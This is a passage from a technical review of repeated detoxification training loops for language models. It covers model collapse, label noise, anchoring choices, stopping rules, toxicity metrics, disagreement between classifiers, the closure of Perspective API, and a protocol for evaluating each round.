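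Label errors add to the problem. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using the previous round's model as the reference. With correct labels, the trained model's win rate against the starting model was 58.2% after the first round, 62.0% after the second and 63.9% after the third. When they swapped one label in ten, the rates were 56.8%, 61.5% and 59.7%. With 1,000 test prompts, the drop in the third round could be chance, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is less likely to be chance. They swapped labels at random, whereas an oracle tends to make errors on the same kinds of text in every round, which could do more harm.

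### What research on self-training implies for the loop

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output. A finite sample misses some rare texts, so the next model can't learn them, and the loss grows over successive rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that adding real data in each generation can reduce it.

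Collapse from sampling alone can be slow. In the bell-curve model that Qiao and colleagues use, with 200 new samples per round and no old data, the variance typically shrinks by about 0.5% per round. About 97.5% of it remains after five rounds, though it eventually disappears. If all earlier data stay in the training set, about 99% remains no matter how many rounds are run. The biased selector in the earlier example did far more damage in five rounds than sampling error would.

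The NADO loop is less exposed to model collapse because its main model learns from a fixed corpus and only the guide trains on the samples. The program computes the target from the model's full probabilities, so a rare word doesn't vanish just because no sample contained it, though the guide can still lower its probability. Quark and other methods that imitate their own samples are more directly exposed.

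The corpus can also restore a floor under the guide's mistakes. Suppose a harmless word makes up a share $c$ of the next tokens at some point in the corpus, and the guide trims it by 10% in every round. The word's probability $p$ stops falling when the two parts of the training loss balance:

$$\frac{c - p}{p\,(1-p)} = \lambda \ln \frac{1}{0.9}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 5$, $p$ levels off at 0.033, about two thirds of the word's share in the corpus. With $\lambda = 10$, it levels off at about half the word's share. This protects only what the corpus contains, and Meng and colleagues note that a toxic corpus may teach the model toxic content that the original model couldn't write.

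Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that supervised training on a fixed dataset limits how far a model can drift from human language, as long as the loss on that dataset never rises. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has no such limit, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning before it is worded. The NADO loop trains on a fixed corpus, but its penalty can raise the loss on that corpus, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

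When a method trains a model on its own output, including enough human text in the training data can prevent collapse. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied, and small, fixed proportions aren't enough.

An outside check can partly replace human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, training on verified self-generated data can improve on the initial model under suitable conditions, without further real answers. An imperfect check can also help. In an arithmetic test in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that had generated them. Selecting examples began to help when selection quality reached about 0.6, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, and perfect selection nearly doubled accuracy.

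These findings suggest that a loop works better with an independent oracle than with a model judging itself. However, they concern accuracy on tasks with correct answers. An oracle that is good on average may also still be badly wrong about one dialect.

### Anchoring to the original model or to the last round

A penalty for moving away from the last round's model limits the size of each step but not the total distance, because each round the penalty is measured from a new model. In the example at the start of this section, the harmless text loses 4% of its frequency per round. If it starts as 5% of all output, the KL divergence between one round's model and the next is about 0.00004 nats. After twenty rounds, the divergence from the original model is 0.0103 nats, about 240 times as much. A penalty for moving away from the original model therefore resists slow, steady drift much more strongly.

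Anchoring to the original model everywhere would hold back detoxification, because that model also writes toxic text. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in dialogue and coding. The model stopped changing early and its reward levelled off when the anchor was fixed, while the reward rose at first and then collapsed when there was no anchor.

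Their alternative was to have the original model make minimal corrections to the current model's replies and train the current model towards the corrected versions. The reward then kept rising while the model moved far from its starting point. But the program used a correction only if the reward function scored it higher than the uncorrected reply. In detoxification, the same filter would discard any correction that the oracle wrongly scored lower than the original reply, so this method could protect fluency without fixing the oracle's shortcuts.

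As a compromise, Fu and Xue averaged the weights of models from different rounds and used the result as the reference. With one label in ten swapped, the third-round win rate was 63.7% with a simple average and 68.4% with learned averaging weights, compared with 59.7% with the latest model alone as the reference.

The best-supported choice for the NADO loop is the adaptive version, which anchors the model to the original on general text only. Its weakness is that a program may apply the toxicity penalty to harmless text that resembles the toxicity data, such as ordinary conversation about minorities. A developer should treat such text as general text.

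### Bounds and stopping rules

There appears to be no published bound on how errors accumulate over rounds of this loop, and the known bounds on the guide's errors cover only a single round. The nearest result is in *ATLAS* (2026), which bounds the total shortfall of a preference-learning method with a moving reference. The bound applies to an idealised setting with a finite set of replies, and the paper states that it is not a guarantee for fine-tuning a full language model.

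A simple inequality does limit one kind of damage. Let $L_t$ be the average ordinary loss on the corpus at the start of round $t$, and $K_t$ the average KL penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$. If training doesn't raise the combined loss, then

$$L_{t+1} \le L_t + \lambda K_t$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a penalty of 0.02 nats per token, the corpus loss can rise by at most 0.1 in that round. Five such rounds could raise the loss by 0.5 and perplexity by about 65%. The limit is loose and doesn't cover harmless text outside the corpus, but a developer can calculate it before each round.

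Without a useful overall guarantee, the decision to stop has to be based on measurements. Meng and colleagues used a fixed five rounds in their main test and gave no stopping rule. The most direct rule is to stop when a score that the loop doesn't train on gets worse, and to return to the best earlier model. In Fu and Xue's test with noisy labels, this would have meant keeping the second-round model. The decline should be larger than sampling error, or the rule will often stop training because of noise.

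The oracle's score may keep improving after the real benefit has ended, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Human raters can provide a second signal by reading a sample of the texts the oracle flags. When they judge most of these harmless, further rounds mainly teach the guide to suppress harmless text. Welbl and colleagues reached this stage after their strongest interventions, and doubted that lowering the automatic score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

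A developer can also set a drift limit before the first round, such as the largest acceptable rise in loss on harmless text about each group. It helps to set the limit in advance because the drift from each round may look small. In the opening example, a 20% limit on the loss of any harmless kind of text would allow five rounds and rule out the sixth, which would remove only one more percentage point of toxicity.

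Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another. This is a sensible safeguard for the NADO loop too, because it works even when the measurements don't detect the kind of text that is disappearing. Their experiments don't show how many rounds are safe for detoxification.

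## Measuring toxicity, text quality and drift

Deciding when to stop the loop takes several measurements, because each one misses some kinds of change.

| Measure | What it reports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity | Average classifier score over all texts | A few very toxic texts among many harmless ones |
| Toxic fraction | Share of texts above a threshold | Whether the toxic texts come from many prompts or a few |
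| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest score among 25 texts per prompt, averaged over prompts | How often the worst case occurs |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one toxic text in 25 | Whether one of the 25 texts was toxic or all of them |
| Perplexity of the output | How surprising the text is to another language model | Bland or repetitive text, which gets a good score |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different sequences of *n* words, divided by the length of the text | Whether the text makes sense |
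| General benchmarks | Accuracy on exam or reasoning questions | Changes in how the model writes |
| Human comparison | How often people prefer one of two texts | Rare failures, because most pairs contain none |

### Counting toxic texts

If each text has a 1% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. If all the toxic texts instead came from 4% of the prompts, each with a 25% risk per text, the toxic fraction would still be 1%, but the toxicity probability would be only about 4%.

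The conversion is just as uncertain in the other direction. Quark's toxicity probability of 3.5% could mean that anywhere from 0.14% to 3.5% of its texts were toxic.

Toxicity probability also depends on the number of samples. With five texts per prompt instead of 25, a 1% risk per text gives a toxicity probability of 4.9%. HELM, a public benchmark that compares many language models, uses five. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) that HELM's results therefore aren't comparable with those of papers that use the usual 25.

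Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability can rank two methods in opposite orders. In a table by Weng and colleagues, the steering method FUDGE has a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity than DExperts (0.302 against 0.314) but nearly three times the toxicity probability (0.371 against 0.128). The figures come from different papers, so differences in scoring may explain some of this contrast.

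A few texts can account for most of the toxicity even when the mean is low. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored 2,000 continuations by Qwen2.5 3B with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The mean was 0.0027 and the mean of the worst tenth was 0.0206, so that tenth supplied about three quarters of the total. The mean of the worst tenth is a useful extra measure, but finer claims about extreme scores need very large samples. Adding noise to the model's input seemed to change the shape of the extreme scores by 0.28 on a standard index with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000.

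### What the prompts and the task test

RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test different weaknesses, so a model can improve on one without improving on the other. RealToxicityPrompts mainly tests whether a model slips into openly abusive language. ToxiGen, a set of about 274,000 sentences, some neutral and some hateful, mainly tests whether a model continues prejudice expressed without slurs.

A model's measured toxicity rate can also depend heavily on the task. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same prompts twice, once to answer and once to summarise. For hateful ToxiGen sentences, the ToxiGen classifier flagged 1.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 29.0% of its summaries. The summarisation instructions required the model to capture the core intent without rephrasing the input, so a faithful summary had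 to repeat the hateful claim. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that the model's safety training failed.

Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in the vocabulary of fields such as finance and sport. Perspective then flagged fewer outputs, which they take as a sign that specialist language misleads the classifier. That may be right, but the rewritten prompts could also have made the outputs less toxic. Human labels on the outputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

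### Fluency, variety and general ability

Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. If a text has a perplexity of 25, the scoring model typically gave each of its tokens a probability of about 1 in 25. Repetition lowers perplexity because repeated words are easy to predict, so researchers also report distinct n-grams. The text "you are kind you are kind" contains five pairs of adjacent words, three of them distinct. Dividing three by the text's six words gives a distinct-2 score of 0.5.

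Weng and colleagues found both signs of narrower text after training GPT-2 Large with DPO, with perplexity falling from 25.6 to 21.6 and distinct-2 from 0.87 to 0.76. The entropy of the continuations, which measures how many different ways the model might continue a prompt, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. But lower perplexity isn't always a bad sign. When they trained Gemma 2B with DPO, a judge model rated its text slightly less varied than the original model's but more fluent (3.94 against 3.76).

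The perplexity of the model's output measures how typical the writing is, based on how well another model predicts it. The model's own perplexity on a fixed set of human texts measures how well it still predicts them. The second measure is better for detecting drift, because the texts stay the same in every round. It can also show which kinds of text the model is getting worse at predicting, whereas MMLU scores can stay level even if the model stops writing naturally about some group.

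Meng and colleagues checked text quality by having OPT-30B, a larger language model released in 2022, compare pairs of continuations of ToxiGen prompts. It chose the adaptive loop's text over the original model's in 51.4% of comparisons, over the filtering baseline's in 61.6%, and over the reinforcement learning baseline's in 61.3%.

The 51.4% is best treated as a tie. With 1,000 pairs the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, and even with 5,000 it would be 0.7. Quality could also have fallen despite the tie. Nearly a quarter of the original model's continuations were toxic, so a judge that penalises toxic text would favour the loop's text even if it were slightly worse written. Comparing only pairs in which both texts are harmless would remove this advantage.

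OPT-30B is also an odd choice of judge. Its developers trained it to predict text, not to follow instructions or assess quality, so its preferences may mostly reflect which text seems more typical. A severe loss of fluency is unlikely given this result, but the result can't replace human ratings.

Human ratings can also miss rare failures. Lu and colleagues had people compare single texts from Quark and from DAPT, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic text. On web prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic in 12% of comparisons and DAPT less toxic in another 12%, but the toxicity probability was 3.5% for Quark and 36% for DAPT. These results can both be right, because a toxicity probability of 36% could mean that as few as 1.4% of DAPT's texts were toxic. Most pairs would then contain no toxic text, so raters would see little difference between the methods. Human comparisons need extra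 pairs from risky prompts to detect such rare failures.

### When one classifier labels and scores

In the main tests of the NADO loop, the same classifier labelled the training samples and scored the results. This was Perspective for RealToxicityPrompts and the ToxiGen classifier for ToxiGen. The evaluation prompts were separate from the training prompts, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new prompts, but not whether it holds under another standard of toxicity.

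Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier flags 180 of them along with 40 harmless ones. If a loop removed only the flagged texts, measured toxicity would fall to zero. The same classifier couldn't detect that 20 of the remaining 780 texts (2.6%) were still toxic, or that 40 of the removed texts were harmless.

The baselines had a similar advantage, because the reinforcement learning method took its reward from the same classifiers. The circularity therefore casts more doubt on the size of the reduction in toxicity than on the ranking of the methods. Meng and colleagues could easily have checked its effect by scoring the RealToxicityPrompts outputs with the ToxiGen classifier and the ToxiGen outputs with Perspective.

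Such a check matters because the two classifiers often disagree. Gugg and colleagues ran four classifiers on every model output and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Of the 24 comparisons, 22 gave a kappa below 0.20, which researchers usually call slight agreement. The kappa between Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier was 0.331 on RealToxicityPrompts but only 0.080 on ToxiGen.

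Suppose each classifier flags 50 of 1,000 texts. At 0.331, they would agree on about 94% of the texts, but they would both flag only 18. At 0.080, they would both flag about six.

The study's overall results exaggerate the disagreement about toxicity, because two of its four classifiers detect whether a model complied with a harmful request rather than whether a text is toxic. Polite instructions for making a weapon should trigger those two but not Perspective. Kappa also tends to be low when few texts are toxic, as in this study. The low agreement between Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier is more relevant, and is a good reason to doubt that a fall measured by one would be equally large on the other.

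### Why scores from different years don't match

Researchers often copy the scores of older methods into new tables. The next table shows expected maximum toxicity for the same methods in Lu et al. (2022) and Weng et al. (2025). PPLM is a steering method from 2020.

| Method | 2022 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527 | 0.385 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.428 |
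| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.196 |

Weng and colleagues measured GPT-2 again but copied the other four scores. As a result, PPLM and DAPT look more toxic than untreated GPT-2 in the 2025 table, although both looked less toxic in 2022. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reused the same mixture of new and copied scores in 2026.

Updates to Perspective could explain all of the change in GPT-2's score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published texts of UDDIA, a 2022 steering method, only months after its paper appeared. The texts' expected maximum toxicity fell by a similar proportion to the fall for Quark in a 2023 test by Abadal Lloret and colleagues.

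| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDIA, same texts | 0.332 | 0.236 | −29% |
| Quark, same published model | 0.196 | 0.148 | −24% |
| GPT-2 Large, new texts | 0.527 | 0.385 | −27% |

Toxicity probability shows the same pattern, falling by about half for both GPT-2 (from 0.520 to 0.254) and Quark. Updates to Perspective therefore probably explain most of the difference between the GPT-2 scores, but Weng and colleagues generated new texts, and small differences in their set-up may have contributed. Scoring the old and new GPT-2 texts together before Perspective closes would settle the question.

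Updates affect methods differently, so multiplying every old score by 0.73 wouldn't fix the tables. Pozzobon and colleagues found that after rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods and DAPT looked less toxic. Rescoring HELM's stored outputs also moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place out of 37, though the benchmark was about six months old.

Some updates clearly corrected mistakes. The opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" had a toxicity score of 0.87 in the original dataset and 0.01 in 2023. But if researchers keep the old prompt labels and rescore only the continuations, the group of "toxic" prompts still contains thousands that the newer classifier classifies as harmless. This makes models look safer on toxic prompts than they are.

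Perplexity doesn't match between the papers either. GPT-2 Large scores 11.3 in the 2022 paper and 25.6 in the 2025 paper, although both used GPT-2 XL to calculate it. Perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective, so the texts or the calculation must have differed. Because Quark's perplexity of 12.5 is far below GPT-2's 25.6, Weng and colleagues suspect that its text is unnatural. But Lu and colleagues measured a slightly higher perplexity for Quark than for GPT-2.

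The mismatch also affects DExperts, whose perplexity of 32.4 both papers copied from 2021 results. Steering nearly tripled perplexity if the baseline is 11.3, but raised it by about a quarter if the baseline is 25.6. If the later figure of 25.6 is the right comparison, Quark's advantage in fluency is much smaller than the 2022 table suggests.

### What replaces Perspective

Researchers will not be able to rescore text with Perspective API once it closes after 31 December 2026. According to the closure notice, Perspective will not directly help users move to another service.

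Perspective's closure affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers, of which 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data and 50 used it to study online discussion. Another 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but the archive has no scores for new model outputs.

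Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers with fixed versions. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. It may therefore share some of Perspective's errors, which makes it a poor independent check on a model trained against Perspective. A replacement for Perspective should also handle long replies. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 English words, which covered a 32-token continuation but not an assistant's typical answer.

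Language models can also label toxicity, but they make different mistakes from human raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared seven models with human raters on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of 1.25 million comments, while the majority of raters flagged 7.6%. Among comments that the raters as a group considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these comments, respectively.

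Changing only the pronouns in comments changed the toxicity labels, so greater hostility doesn't fully explain why comments with many instances of "you" were labelled toxic more often. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven models had this bias. Using such a model as an oracle could teach the guide to avoid addressing the reader. The risk may be smaller for assistants, because Haiku didn't show the bias on conversations between people and chatbots.

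A model can agree better with human raters overall and still get a trend wrong. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the raters better than Gemma 3 27B did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. Yet Haiku's ratings suggested that toxicity rises in deeper replies, while the human and Gemma ratings showed a slight fall.

Yue used Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective, which had stopped accepting new users, so the study doesn't directly compare language models with Perspective. Perspective's best-documented errors involve words for identity groups and dialects. Switching to a language model may replace this bias with a different one, so a developer should test for both.

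### How toxic instruction-tuned models are

Gugg and colleagues' baseline results suggest that instruction-tuned models rarely write openly toxic text. The table shows the share of replies that Perspective flagged on RealToxicityPrompts and the share that the ToxiGen classifier flagged on hateful ToxiGen sentences.

| Model | Toxic web prompts | Non-toxic web prompts | Hateful ToxiGen sentences |
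|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first column covers only about 220 prompts, so Qwen2's 0.5% represents a single reply. Zhou's results for four slightly newer models are similar, with mean Detoxify scores of around 0.003. However, about one in 700 continuations by Mistral Nemo was still very toxic, scoring above 0.9.

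Other studies report much higher rates. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, for example, reports 34% to 40% on ToxiGen prompts. This large gap probably comes more from differences in classifiers, prompt formats and definitions than from the models. The low figures are more plausible for openly abusive text, but they may leave out subtler prejudice. Gugg and colleagues and Zhou tested only models from 2023 or 2024, so these results don't show how toxic the leading assistants of late 2026 are.

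A detoxification loop is harder to evaluate when the model rarely writes toxic text to begin with. If a model writes toxic text 0.1% of the time, 5,000 test continuations will contain about five toxic ones. A developer would need about 47,000 continuations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.05%. Prompts that elicit toxic text more often reduce this number, but they don't represent ordinary use.

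### Whether toxicity comes back

A low toxicity score straight after training may not last. Developers often fine-tune released models, which can undo earlier safety training, even unintentionally. A relearning test measures how quickly toxicity returns when the detoxified model is fine-tuned again, on either a little toxic text or ordinary data. The original model should receive the same training for comparison, since toxic data would make any model more toxic.

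The 2026 paper on REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimisation) uses tests of this kind. It starts from the premise that methods such as DPO can make toxic text less likely while leaving the model's internal representation of toxicity largely intact, so a little further training brings the behaviour back. REPO instead trains the model to process toxic text internally in much the same way as harmless text, and the resulting models were more resistant to relearning toxic behaviour.

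The NADO loop also trains on output probabilities alone, so it may have the same weakness. Meng and colleagues' three sets of experiments don't include a relearning test.

### A protocol for a repeated loop

Before the first round, the developer should set aside several thousand prompts that training never uses. These should include toxic and non-toxic web prompts, ToxiGen sentences and ordinary requests. The text length, sampling settings and classifier versions should stay the same in every round. The developer should score the original model first, and should save every generated text so that a better classifier can rescore all the rounds later.

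After every round, the developer can then run these checks:

| Check | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic fraction, mean of the worst tenth and chance of a toxic text in 25, for each prompt set | Improvement on one prompt set but not the others |
| Held-out classifier | The same scores from a classifier with different training data from the oracle's | The oracle's score falls but the held-out score doesn't |
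| Writing | Output perplexity and distinct n-grams, read together | Both fall |
| Drift | Loss on fixed human texts, compared with the original model | A steady rise, even if each step is small |
| Dialects and identity groups | Loss and false-positive rate for each group separately | One group gets worse faster than the average |
| General ability | Benchmarks and ordinary requests | A fall larger than sampling error |

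For the identity checks, a developer can take a harmless sentence, change only the group it mentions, and see whether the label changes. Yue's pronoun test works this way. Dialects are harder to test because a rewritten sentence may sound unnatural, so speakers of the dialect should check the examples.

People should read some texts after every round, including texts the classifiers do not flag. Suppose a round produces 5,000 test continuations and the held-out classifier flags 200. Raters read all 200 and find 110 toxic. They also read 400 of the other 4,800, picked at random, and find four toxic. Each of those four represents 12 texts, so the estimated toxic total is $110 + 4 \times 12 = 158$, or 3.2%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 600 texts picked entirely at random. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because every text had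 a known chance of being read.

Repeatedly using the same prompts to choose the best round inflates the chosen model's scores. The developer should therefore keep a second set of prompts and use it only once, to produce the chosen model's final scores. The developer should also run the relearning test at this stage, on a copy of the model. If the developer has the resources to repeat the whole loop, doing so with different random seeds would show how much of the improvement is due to luck.
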